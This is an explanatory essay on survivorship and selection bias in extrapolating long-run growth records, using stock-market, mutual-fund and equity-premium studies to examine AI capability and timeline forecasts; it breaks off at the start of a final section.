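# Survivorship and selection bias in extrapolating long-run growth trends to AI

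## What does it mean for a growth record to be selected?

Selection bias is the error that arises when the process that picked the cases is related to the thing under study. In its best-known form, survivorship bias, failures drop out of the data and the survivors are treated as representative of all cases. Both biases affect forecasts that extend a long record of growth, because the records that people keep, publish and study tend to belong to things that went on growing. Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) extend such records, which raises the general question of how much reason we have to expect a trend to continue because it has held for decades.

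A trend here is a steady direction in a series of measurements, such as a price that rises about 5% every year. To extrapolate is to extend the trend past the last measurement. In *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, Armstrong (2001) says the basic assumption is that the variable will continue to behave as it has. One of his examples is the price of gasoline in the United States from 1962 to 1981. The price rose over that period, so an extrapolation would rise too. But most of the increase was inflation, apart from a jump in 1979–81 that Armstrong attributes to collusion among oil producers. He suggests trimming those three years before extrapolating, which shows that the forecaster has to judge which data to use.

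People also extrapolate from some cases to others. To predict whether a job applicant will last a year, Armstrong would take the last 50 people hired for that type of job and count how many did. Those 50 hires form a reference class, the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A forecaster can also judge whether a trend will last by counting how many similar trends lasted. But if the employer in the hiring example keeps files only on current staff, everyone in the files who joined more than a year ago has lasted more than a year, and the base rate comes out at 100%.

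Heckman (1990), in *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, writes that selection bias arises whenever something other than simple random sampling determines who enters the sample, whether the statistician or the subjects make the choice. The textbook example of survivorship, which Lehmann (2025) repeats in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, is the study of damaged aircraft. Investigators can examine only the planes that returned, so they see the damage a plane can survive but not the damage that brings it down.

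### Five per cent growth and a one per cent chance of ruin

Suppose 100 stock markets open in the same year. Each grows by exactly 5% a year but has a 1% chance every year of total loss through war, revolution or expropriation. This yearly chance of ending, given that the market has lasted until now, is its hazard. After a century, about 37 markets are likely to be open (100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). A historian who collects the price series of those 37 finds 5% growth in every market in every year.

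An investor at the start had reason to expect less than 5%. A dollar turns into $1.05 with probability 0.99 and into nothing with probability 0.01, so its expected value after a year is 0.99 × $1.05 = $1.0395, a return of 3.95%. This is the ex ante return, calculated before the outcome is known, while 5% is the ex post return, calculated after the market has survived. Both are correct, but 5% is too high a forecast for a market that still faces the risk of being wiped out.

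Compounding makes a gap of about one percentage point large over a century. A dollar in a surviving market grows to about $131, while the average across all 100 markets, including the 63 or so where it is worth nothing, is about $48. The typical market does worse than that average, since half of them have become worthless within 69 years.

If the hazard doubles to 2%, the expected return falls to 2.9% and only about 13 markets last the century, but each of those 13 still has a record of 5% a year. Because the survivors' growth rates are the same at either hazard, they can't be used to estimate it. That requires finding the markets that closed or reasoning from how long the survivors have lasted.

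Real markets are more likely to close after they have already fallen a long way, so survival distorts the growth figures as well as hiding the chance of ruin. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, pointed out that researchers who study returns implicitly condition on the security having survived into their sample. Goetzmann (2000), in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, later described the model behind that work, in which a price moves randomly around a rising path and disappears if it touches a floor. The higher the floor, the more the survivors' returns overstate what an investor could have expected. Finance researchers suspect that the United States is such a survivor, because its share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, against a median of 0.8% in other countries.

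### Three ways to get a selected record

In the market example, failures leave the dataset, as often happens with mutual funds. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, ranked American share funds by their returns over the five years to December 2020 and followed them for five more. By the end of 2025, 23% of the funds in the bottom quarter had merged or closed, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Averaging the ten-year returns of only the funds still open in 2025 therefore leaves out more than twice as large a share of the bottom quarter as of the top. Keeping the merged and closed funds in the data is tedious but fixes this well. The scorecard does so by using a database built for the purpose and ranking every fund that was available at each date.

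A record can mislead even when no data is missing, because someone can choose afterwards which series to show. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) studies a practice in which a fund company starts several funds in private, waits a few years, and opens only some of them to the public. Funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, but the advantage disappeared once they opened to the public. In *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, a Darden School of Business article on this research, Evans describes a firm that started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its performance from then on was mediocre. Luck alone can produce such a fund. If each of ten funds has an independent 10% chance of exceptional returns, the company has a 65% chance of ending up with at least one whose returns it can advertise accurately.

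A growth record can be selected without anyone intending to deceive. A writer who wants to illustrate steady technical progress will choose a series that progressed steadily, and readers will remember that series.

In the remaining case, the observer could not have existed had the process failed. Every living person descends from an unbroken line, thousands of generations long, of people who survived childhood and had children. This does not show that childhood used to be safe, because if any of those ancestors had died at five, the person looking back would not exist. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Old parish registers help correct for it for families, because they list other people's children who died, and the clerk's existence did not depend on those children surviving. There is no such record for a catastrophe that would have killed everybody, so some writers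 argue that the human past looks safer than it was, an effect they call the anthropic shadow.

This differs from ordinary attrition. When a stock market closes or a technology stalls, plenty of people remain to write about it. Their accounts may be hard to find, and few people may look for them, but the evidence exists. Goetzmann's remark that "history is written by the winners" refers largely to this kind of recoverable evidence, and he and a colleague recovered much of it by assembling the records of 39 national markets.

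### How extrapolation enters AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, takes AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It covers forecasts based on expert polls, forecasting platforms and prediction markets, models built on computing power, and simple extrapolation of measured trends. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

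Forecasters extend three main records. The first is computing power, usually measured as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The second is measured capability, in the form of test scores or the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The third is economic output, above all gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The first two records bear on when a system of some power will first exist, while output bears on when such systems will change the world at large, which may be much later. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which the productivity gains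 from electricity lagged its adoption by two to four decades.

To get a date from a growth record, a forecaster picks a threshold and extends the trend until it reaches that threshold. In models based on computing power, the threshold is typically an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and the date is the year developers are projected to have that much available. These estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so the choice of threshold can affect the date more than the trend does.

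The time horizon is a simpler example. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, and in December 2025 METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching 40 hours, a full working week, would take three more doublings. At the old pace that is 21 months, or roughly September 2027. Faster growth in the latest models would bring the date forward.

This calculation leaves out the chance that the trend breaks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this chance is 10% each year. The trend then has an 83% chance of lasting the 21 months and a 7% chance of lasting 25 years. Leaving out the risk of a break therefore matters little in a forecast for next year but can make a forecast for mid-century badly wrong, though a broken trend may only slow down and reach the threshold late.

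Sarma and colleagues openly make an assumption of this kind. Their analysis largely supposes that investment, scaling and improvement will persist. They acknowledge that AI has been through "winters" of stalled research and could enter another, but they do not develop that possibility. In the terms of the market example, their forecast is conditional on survival. It is reasonable as long as readers do not mistake it for the ex ante figure.

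The first limit of trend extrapolation that Sarma and colleagues list is that it assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Armstrong had reached a similar view of extrapolation in general. He ranked historical data as the best of four sources for forecasting small changes and the worst for large ones, behind analogous cases and experiments. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody knows how closely the things researchers can measure track general intelligence, and that a test score loses its meaning once developers train towards it. They rate the robustness of compute trends as high and that of specific timeline predictions and economic forecasts as low. These ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts.

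No one can yet check an AGI forecast against the outcome. Smaller milestones offer some feedback, but scoring them too early introduces a selection effect. A question such as whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve "yes" in any year until then, but can resolve "no" only in 2030. Anyone who collects the answers in 2026 will therefore find only "yes" answers. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly, and found that the forecasts looked too low at each collection date before the last. The effect also appeared in 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Dropping every question whose deadline has not passed removes the bias, and Metaculus corrects for it in its published track record. If left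 uncorrected in a set of AI milestones, the bias would make forecasters look too cautious and progress look faster than they had expected, even if their probabilities had been perfect.

Sarma and colleagues do not include how the trends themselves were selected in their survey's list of limits for extrapolation. They raise selection when they discuss polls, where optimists about AI may be over-represented among the experts. They count it as a strength of extrapolation that similar methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, and cite Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Moore's Law is probably the most famous trend in technology, and it is famous because it held. It is a reference class of one, and people chose it after seeing how it turned out. A fairer test would take trends picked before their outcomes were known and count how many broke.

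## What does survival do to the statistics of a record?

The 100 markets in the earlier example grew at a steady 5% until something wiped them out, but real markets tend to close after long falls. We can use Brown and colleagues' floor model to calculate how much this distorts the histories of the markets that remain.

### A price that disappears at a floor

Working with the logarithm of the price is easiest because it turns percentage changes into distances. The log price rises by μ a year on average (the drift), and random shocks move it up or down by a typical σ a year (the volatility). It starts a distance d above the floor. If the price ever touches the floor, the market closes for good and its history is dropped from the sample.

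Let S(d) be the chance that a market at distance d never touches the floor. A moment later the price will have moved and the chance will have moved with it. But the average change in the chance must be zero, because today's figure already allows for every move the price might make. The drift contributes μS′ to that average change and the shocks contribute ½σ²S″, where S′ is the slope of S and S″ its curvature. So

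½σ²S″ + μS′ = 0.

Kogan (2010), in *Crossing Probabilities of the Brownian Motion*, a handout for a course at MIT's Sloan School, uses the same argument for a price with no drift. When the drift is positive, every solution has the form A + B·exp(−2μd/σ²). A market on the floor has no chance of surviving, so S(0) = 0. One infinitely far above it is safe, so S approaches 1. These two conditions give A = 1 and B = −1, and the chance of surviving for ever is

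S(d) = 1 − exp(−2μd/σ²).

With a drift of 2% and a volatility of 20%, 2μ/σ² is 1, and the formula reduces to 1 minus the ratio of the floor price to the current price. Half of the markets that start at twice the floor price survive for ever, as do 87.5% of those that start at eight times the floor price.

The survivors' growth rate follows from these survival chances. Suppose that, of 200 markets at twice the floor price, 100 rise by 10% and 100 fall by 10%. The chance of survival becomes 54.5% for the risers and 44.4% for the fallers, so about 55 risers and 44 fallers will last. A historian who studies only the survivors will find that 55% of them rose at that point, although the odds were even. At eight times the floor price, the same moves leave about 89 risers and 86 fallers, which is almost an even split.

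For very small moves, this weighting adds σ²S′/S to the drift. Putting in the formula for S gives an extra 2μ/(exp(2μd/σ²) − 1), and adding the original μ gives the survivors' drift:

μ·coth(μd/σ²).

Here coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, which is very large near zero and approaches 1 as its argument grows. *Supremum distribution of Bessel process of drifting Brownian motion* (2015) gives the same expression, for a volatility of one, as the drift of a random walk conditioned on never reaching zero.

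### The gap closes as the price climbs

At twice the floor price, the survivors drift upwards at 6% a year, three times the true rate. At eight times the floor price, they drift upwards at about 2.6%. The bias shrinks farther from the floor because nearly every path that starts far above it survives, so leaving out the few that don't hardly changes the average.

The 6% drift also falls towards 2% as the survivors climb away from the floor. The table shows how much of the bias remains over a century. Growth is the average yearly rise in the log price, and its true value is 2% in every row.

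| Starting price as a multiple of the floor | Never touch the floor | Survivors' drift at the start | Close within 100 years | Average growth of markets still open after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.0% | 46% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 75% | 3.3% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 2.6% | 8% | 2.3% |

Survival can bias a shorter record more. Among markets that start at twice the floor price, those still open after 25 years have grown by about 3.7% a year, compared with 3.0% for those still open after a century. *Re-emerging Markets* (Goetzmann and Jorion, 1999) also links greater bias in annual returns to shorter market histories, using simulations in which a market's price had to end above a threshold.

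Very close to the floor, the survivors' drift is roughly σ²/d, which doesn't depend on the underlying trend μ. A market at 1.1 times the floor price that goes on to survive has a drift of about 42% a year, whether its underlying trend is 2% or zero.

Choosing records by their success can even hide the direction of the trend. Suppose a historian collects markets that climbed from twice the floor price to eight times the floor price without touching the floor. If the true drift is 2% a year, 57% of markets do so. If it is −2%, only 14% do. But the formula μ·coth(μd/σ²) has the same value for −μ as for μ, so the successful markets have the same drift at every point in both cases. *On Maximum Increase and Decrease of Brownian Motion* gives the general result, which depends on the size of the drift but not its sign. No statistical test on the successful price histories, however long they are,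 could tell whether the true drift was positive or negative, so the historian would also have to count the markets that failed.

### False patterns in the survivors' history

The survivors' drift also rises with volatility, even when the true drift stays the same. Take three groups of markets, all with a true drift of 2% and all starting at twice the floor price. At 10% volatility, 94% survive for ever, and the survivors start out growing at 2.3%. At 20% volatility, half survive and start out growing at 6%. At 30%, only 27% survive, and they start out growing at 13%. All three groups had the same expected growth, but anyone comparing only the survivors would find that riskier markets grew faster and might conclude that investors were rewarded for bearing risk. Brown and colleagues saw an immediate implication for the equity premium puzzle, the problem that American shares have beaten safe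 assets by more than standard theory can explain.

Survival also creates patterns over time. Survivors start near the floor and move away from it, so their average return is higher early in the record than late. A true random walk has no such tendency, so tests for long-run patterns are biased towards rejecting a random walk even when the price follows one.

Survival also creates the illusion that prices bounce back. Among markets that survive, expected drift is 2.6% when the price is eight times the floor and 6% when it has fallen to twice the floor. Buying after a fall therefore looks like a good rule in the survivors' records. But an investor who bought at twice the floor, not knowing whether the market would survive, had an expected drift of 2% and an even chance that the market would one day close. Goetzmann explains that a series that wanders far from its usual level is more likely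 to drop out, so the series that last tend to be those that came back.

Goetzmann's example is the London stock market in the early 1970s. Economists had found that high dividends relative to share prices tended to precede good returns in Britain. Much of that evidence came from this one episode, when prices plunged and then recovered, earning high returns for anyone who bought at the bottom. Goetzmann writes that "we will never know" whether the recovery was ever certain. He and Jorion simulated markets that had to survive and found that regressions on the survivors were biased towards finding predictability where there was none.

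The same thing happens when researchers select histories by whether an event occurred. Companies usually split their shares, replacing each share with two or more cheaper ones, after the price has risen. Studies of splits therefore leave out companies whose share price on the announcement date was below its previous average. Brown and colleagues showed that this condition alone is enough to produce the rise seen before the announcement. They suspected a similar effect in studies of company earnings, where a big announcement seems to predict later share performance, because firms in financial distress appear in the data only if they survive the announcement.

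### What happened to mutual funds

Funds are a better test of these ideas than national markets because there are thousands of them and many have closed. Around 1990, several studies reported that funds with good past returns went on to do well. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that survival could produce this pattern even if no fund had skill, as long as some were more volatile than others.

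Suppose two kinds of fund both match the market on average, but steady funds' returns typically stray 5 points from the market in a year and volatile funds' returns stray 15. Any fund that falls more than 10 points behind the market closes. After a year, the surviving steady funds have beaten the market by 0.3 points on average and the surviving volatile funds by 6.4, because closures remove far more of the volatile funds' bad years. Among funds that survive two years, the first-year winners are disproportionately volatile, so they tend to win again in the second year. A researcher with data only on survivors would mistake this persistence for skill.

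Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely replicated the 1992 simulation. They gave 600 funds no skill and different levels of risk, then removed the worst 10% each year for four years, leaving 393. Over 5,000 runs, splitting the survivors into a better and a worse half reproduced the false persistence. When the survivors were sorted into eight groups, the worst group did better the following year than the groups just above it, so the plot of later returns against earlier rank was J-shaped. This happened because volatile funds are common at the very bottom as well as at the top, and those that survive do well on average in other years. Real funds, however, showed an almost unbroken rise from the worst group to the best. Hendricks and colleagues concluded that the short-run persistence in fund returns was genuine and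 that survival alone could not account for it.

Survival can also hide real persistence in performance. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) explains that the direction of the false pattern depends on how funds close. If funds close after one bad year, differences in volatility create false persistence. If they close only after several poor years, the missing funds are mostly repeated losers, and the losers that remain are the ones that recovered, so performance seems to reverse. American funds appear to follow the multi-year pattern. When Carhart and colleagues ranked funds by past returns, the gap in later performance between the best and worst groups was smaller among survivors than in the full data.

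Carhart and colleagues studied 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, including 725 that had disappeared by the end. About 3.6% of funds vanished each year, mostly through mergers, and the vanished funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The researchers built every sample of each length that could be drawn from those 34 years, once with all the funds and once with only those still open at the end of the sample. Leaving out the closed funds raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples and 0.66 in ten-year samples. The bias was 0.85 points at fifteen years and levelled off at about 1 point. These figures are probably a little low, because they could find no returns for 53 of the funds.

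The bias grows with the length of the sample because poor returns take time to close a fund. For example, if a fund closes when its total return over two years is too low, a return from the middle of the sample counts toward two of those totals, one with the year before and one with the year after. A return from the final year counts toward only one, or none if the fund opened that year. A one-year sample consists entirely of final-year returns, but they make up little of a long sample. In simulated fund industries that lost 3.5% of their funds a year, Carhart and colleagues found a bias of 0.40 points at every sample length when one bad year could close a fund. When closure depended on five years of returns, the bias rose from 0.20 points in one-year samples to 0.66 points in thirty-year samples.

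If a market survives as long as it stays above a fixed floor, it is almost safe once it has climbed far enough, so the yearly bias shrinks over a century. A fund stays at risk because investors and managers judge it on its recent returns, and a good decade does not excuse the next three bad years. A long record is therefore reassuring only if early success protected the thing it measures. If people would have dropped the series whenever its growth slowed, the yearly bias does not shrink, however long the record gets.

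### How many failures does a large bias need?

Li and Xu argued in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (2002) that survival could not explain much of the American equity premium. They derived a relationship between the average bias and the ex ante chance of survival, and concluded that a large bias requires a chance of market failure that looks unrealistically high given the history of the world's financial markets.

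If the price starts at twice the floor, half of all markets eventually close, and survival bias initially raises growth by 4 percentage points, from 2% to 6% a year. Over a century the bias averages only about 1 point, and even that requires 46% of markets to close within the hundred years. Starting closer to the floor does not increase the average much. If the price starts just above the floor, almost every market closes, and the few that last a century grow by about 3.6% a year, which is only 1.6 points too high.

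Survivorship bias also has an upper limit that does not depend on the barrier model. Suppose a share p of markets survives for T years. The closed markets are worth at least nothing, so the average value of all the markets is at least p times the average value of the survivors. The compound growth of the survivors' average value can therefore exceed that of the whole group by at most ln(1/p)/T a year. This measures the growth of average wealth, so it differs somewhat from the table, which averages growth rates. If half the markets survive a century, the limit is 0.7 points a year. In the earlier example of 100 markets, about 37% survive and the closed markets are worth nothing, so the bias reaches its limit of 1 point. A bias of 4 points over a century would require 98% of markets to fail.

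The ceiling limits the bias much less for short records. A 4-point bias requires only 63% of the candidates to fail over 25 years, and only a third over ten years. Li and Xu's objection also doesn't apply to mutual funds, where failures are numerous and Carhart and colleagues counted them.

For national stock markets, the strength of the objection depends on how likely failure was, and a survivor's record can mislead even if no market closed. In *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor*, van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked at crashes that other countries suffered and the United States happened to avoid, and attributed about a third of the US equity premium to survivorship.

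## How much of the long-run return on shares is survivorship?

The equity premium, the extra return on shares over a safe asset such as short-term government debt, has averaged about 6 percentage points a year in the United States over the past century. Estimates of long-run share returns have usually used American data alone, partly because it is convenient to use the University of Chicago's file of share prices, which runs without a break from 1926. Chambers, Dimson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Run Asset Returns* that this convenience itself results from success, since countries whose markets did well tend to have good records. The period also matters, as they found that in older data shares beat bonds by only a little in Britain and by almost nothing in the United States.

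### Rebuilding 39 national markets

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share-price indexes for 39 countries, including some whose markets had closed for good. They used old League of Nations and United Nations statistics as well as modern commercial data, and adjusted for inflation mainly with wholesale prices. American share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, the highest rate of the 39 countries, against a median of 0.8% elsewhere. Over 75 years, a dollar grows to about $24 at the American rate and about $1.80 at the median rate.

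Jorion and Goetzmann had to decide what to record when an exchange shut. London's closed for less than a week in September 1939, but Tokyo's was shut from September 1945 to May 1949, according to Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*. Where trading resumed, Jorion and Goetzmann spread the change between the last price before the gap and the first price after it evenly over the missing months. An index that stood at 100 at the closure and 30 at the reopening four years later would appear to fall by 2.5% every month. The total loss is correct, but the record looks much calmer than the experience of an owner who could not sell.

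Some exchanges never reopened, and others reopened with no link to the old prices. Jorion and Goetzmann assumed that shareholders in Czechoslovakia, Egypt, Greece, Hungary, Poland and Romania lost 75% in the month their country's series ended. They built a world index, weighting countries by the size of their economies because they lacked reliable market values for the whole period.

*A Century of Global Stock Markets* (Goetzmann and Jorion, 1997), an earlier version of the study, shows how much the failures matter to such an index by building it in three ways. According to NBER's summary of the paper (1997), an index that counted each market only since its last break grew by 5.35% a year from 1921 to 1995. Linking prices across temporary closures, while still leaving out the markets that failed permanently, lowered the figure to 4.86%. Adding the failed markets, on the assumption that they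 lost half their value, lowered it to 4.74%. Most of the bias therefore came from dropping the bad early years of markets that recovered, such as Germany's and Japan's, and only 0.12 percentage points came from leaving out the permanent failures.

That is about the largest bias this number of failures could produce. If six of 39 markets failed over 76 years, 85% survived, and the ceiling on survivorship bias derived earlier comes to 0.22 points a year. Counting Russia and China, which were not among the 39, as failures too raises it to about 0.3 points.

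### What is a share worth when its owner has no rights?

Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue that the 75% loss is too small, because a share is worthless to someone with no secure right to sell it and spend the money. They set a market to zero when its country lost its civil and property rights, and put the country back in the index once those rights returned. They set Germany to zero in March 1933, when the Enabling Act ended parliamentary government, and France in June 1940, although trading resumed there the following March.

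This lowers the growth of the world index from 1921 to 1996, in dollars and before inflation, from 6.87% to 6.36% a year. Without the United States the fall is larger, from 6.28% to 5.20%, so a dollar invested in 1921 grows to $47 instead of $102.

Almost all of the difference comes from writing off large markets that reopened. Raising the loss on permanently closed markets from 75% to 100% adds little, because those markets made up about 3% of the world index. Losing the remaining quarter of their value lowers world wealth by 0.75% once, or 0.01 points a year. Total loss is the right figure for owners whose property the Nazi state confiscated, but it is too high for a shareholder who still held the same shares when trading resumed. It is best used as an upper bound, which is what Białkowski and Ronn call it.

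They also examined whether investors expected the closures. Polish shares fell 23% between February 1939 and the German invasion, and French shares fell by about the same amount before the armistice. But British shares fell 55% between February 1938 and July 1940, and Swedish shares fell 36%, and both markets survived. By the end of May 1945, British shares had more than doubled from their low. Across all 39 markets, though, prices fell by an average of 27% in the year before a permanent break and 16% in the year before a temporary one.

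The Polish and French closures look more like the sudden losses in the example of 100 markets than like a slide to the floor in the barrier model. The correction for them is therefore roughly equal to the hazard, a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

### Records that begin after the disaster

Share records can also overstate returns in markets that survived, because they can start after the worst years. In 2002 Dimson, Marsh and Staunton of London Business School compared their own national records from 1900 with the standard published histories. The usual British series started at the end of 1918, the Dutch in 1947, the German in 1952 and the Japanese in 1971, each after a war or a period of upheaval. Across 16 countries, returns in the published histories were 3 percentage points a year higher than in the full histories since 1900, which nearly doubled the apparent equity premium.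 Chambers and colleagues call this easy-data bias. It can be so large because a late start removes the losses and also shortens the period over which returns are averaged.

Even the American record leaves out some failures. The Second Bank of the United States made up almost 30% of the stock market's value before the Panic of 1837, and its shares then fell from $120 to $1.50. Jeremy Siegel's widely used history of American shares omits the bank because his sources did. An omission of that size would raise the measured annual return over a century by about 0.35 percentage points.

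Critics faulted the first version of the Dimson dataset for leaving out markets that collapsed, such as Russia's, and markets that declined, such as Austria's, according to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk*. The compilers later added them. In the 2013 edition of their yearbook, they assumed that shareholders lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949, and included both countries again from the early 1990s, when their markets reopened.

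The effect on a world index is small. Making the same assumption for domestic bondholders, and adding Austria, lowered the real return on the world bond index only from 1.75% to 1.70% a year. When a market that makes up 5% of an index goes to zero, an investor in the index loses 5% of their wealth once, which is 0.04 points a year over 126 years, whereas a Russian with all their savings in Russian shares lost everything.

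*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) now covers 35 markets in detail and 90 in its world index. American shares have returned 6.6% a year after inflation since 1900. Before inflation they returned 9.8%, compared with 8.5% for an index of developed markets that includes the United States and 6.9% for emerging markets. South Africa has the highest return in the dataset, about 7% a year after inflation, according to Daily Investor, a South African news site.

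The yearbook also reports that shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous investment histories. This is strong evidence about those countries, but it can't show how shares do in a country picked at random in 1900, because the sample leaves out Russia and China, whose histories were interrupted.

### The chance of losing money over 30 years

A saver can't judge the chance of a bad outcome from an average return alone. In *Stocks for the Long Run*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) estimated that chance for developed countries, using a combined total of about 2,700 years of returns from 39 countries between 1841 and 2019. To avoid hindsight, they classified countries as developed using only facts an investor could have known at the time. Before 1948, a country enters the sample when the share of its workers in farming drops below half. From 1948, it enters by joining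 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or its predecessor. Countries stay in the sample after a bad outcome, and the study follows their returns through wars, hyperinflations, revolutions and exchange closures.

The study used a block bootstrap. To simulate one investor, it drew a run of consecutive months from a country's record, then another run, and so on until it had 30 years of returns. Drawing whole runs keeps slumps and recoveries together, which drawing single months would not. The study repeated this many times to find the spread of outcomes.

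The investor lost money after inflation in 12.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when the same method was applied to American data alone. A dollar became less than $0.47 in the worst 5% of cases and more than $23.30 in the best 5%. Someone who bought Japanese shares at the end of 1989, when that market was the world's largest, had lost 21% after inflation 30 years later. The chance of a result that poor, as estimated from American data, was 0.5%.

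The American figure is fragile because a century contains only three separate 30-year periods, and reshuffling one country's monthly returns can't produce a disaster that the country never had.

*The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers 38 countries and adds bonds, bills and foreign shares. The chance of a 30-year loss on domestic shares was similar, at 12.6%, and for a portfolio spread across foreign markets it was 4.1%. But government bonds lost money in 27% of cases and bills in 37%, because inflation and war ruined lenders too. Including failed markets therefore lowers the return on shares by more than it lowers their premium over bonds. On average, a dollar in domestic shares became $7.45 over 30 years, compared with $2.34 in bonds.

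Survivorship can create a false rebound after prices fall, but the follow-up also suggests that some of the rebound is real. In data that include failed markets, investors who bought when prices were low relative to dividends had a 7.3% chance of a loss over 30 years, compared with 16.2% for those who bought when prices were high.

### Why the estimates range from almost nothing to three points

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

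| Comparison | Period | Gap in growth or return, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| US minus the median of other countries, prices only, after inflation (Jorion and Goetzmann) | 1921–1996 | 3.5 |
| US minus the rest of the world weighted by GDP, prices only, in dollars (Jorion and Goetzmann) | 1921–1996 | 0.2 |
| The same, with total losses where rights collapsed (Białkowski and Ronn) | 1921–1996 | 1.1 |
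| US minus the rest of the world (Chambers and colleagues) | Long run | 2 to 3 |
| World index since each market's last break, minus the index with failed markets restored (Goetzmann and Jorion) | 1921–1995 | 0.6 |
| Published national histories minus full histories, average of 16 countries (Chambers and colleagues) | From 1900 | 3 |

The largest disagreement is between the first two rows, which come from the same researchers and the same 39 markets. A median gives Uruguay the same weight as Germany, while an index weighted by GDP mostly reflects large economies. Spreading money across countries also raises compound growth, because losses in one place partly cancel gains in another. Compound growth is roughly the average yearly return minus half the square of the volatility. A typical country's share index had a volatility of about 23%, which lowers compound growth by 2.6 points a year. The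 basket of non-American markets had a volatility of about 12%, for a reduction of 0.7 points. So about 2 of the 3.5 points between the United States and the median country reflect the effect of holding a single market.

Both comparisons are valid. The median is closer to the prospects of a saver in 1921 who could invest only at home and didn't know which country would do well, while the weighted index describes someone who could invest worldwide.

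The choice of average also matters. In Białkowski and Ronn's data, Argentine shares rose by a simple average of 20% a year in dollars between 1939 and 1996, more than twice the American rate. But their volatility was 61%, and by the same rule of thumb an investor who held them throughout would have earned about 1% a year. Van Binsbergen and colleagues compared 55 countries using simple yearly averages. By that measure the American return does not look exceptional, because it was about what the country's exposure to world market movements would predict.

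Jorion and Goetzmann also had data only on prices, not dividends. Leaving out dividends lowers every country's measured return and can distort comparisons between countries. If two markets each return 6% a year, but companies pay out 2% as dividends in one and 5% in the other, prices rise by 4% in the first and only 1% in the second. Jorion and Goetzmann's 3.5-point gap is therefore a gap in price growth, and the gap in total returns could be larger or smaller. Van Binsbergen and colleagues did include dividends when they attributed a third of the American premium, about 2 points, to survivorship.

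### The best of 39

Leaving failed markets out of the data and using the United States to represent all markets are separate problems. Adding every closed exchange back would correct the world index but wouldn't change the American figure. Using that figure to forecast returns on shares in general would still mean relying on a market chosen after it was known to have done well.

Chance alone can give the best-performing market a large lead. Suppose 39 markets had the same expected growth and a volatility of 20%. Over 76 years, luck would typically move each market's average growth up or down by 2.3 points, and the luckiest market would finish about 5 points above the median. With a correlation of 0.3 between markets, its lead would be about 4 points. The American lead over the median was 3.5 points, so the lead by itself is no evidence that the United States had better prospects than the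 other markets.

Some evidence of America's relative safety might have been available to investors in advance. Białkowski and Ronn note that the American mainland has faced no serious threat of invasion since 1814, and an investor in 1921 would have known that it lay between two oceans. But that investor could also have known that Argentina was one of the ten richest countries in the world and had been growing faster than Canada and Australia.

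Van Binsbergen and colleagues tried to work out what such an investor should have believed. They called any year in which shares fell by more than 30% a crash, and supposed that each country's crash risk came from a common distribution that the investor had to learn from every market at once. In the simplest version of their model, the estimate for one country is

(crashes seen there + α) / (years observed + α + β),

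where α and β act like an imaginary earlier record, with α crashes and β quiet years, learned from the other countries. If that record amounts to 2 crashes in 20 years, a country with 23 quiet years has an estimated risk of 4.7% a year instead of zero. A country with one crash in a century has an estimated risk of 2.5%. The longer a country's own record, the less the others count.

In the full model, which also allows for years when crashes spread across countries, the estimated American risk fell further and further below the world average, especially after 1950. Part of the 2 points is luck, because crashes that could have happened did not. The rest comes from learning. As the feared crashes failed to arrive, investors became willing to pay more for the same shares, and the rise in price added to the measured return. That gain can't be repeated indefinitely, because investors' fear of a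 crash can only fall so far.

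## What does a long unbroken run say about the future?

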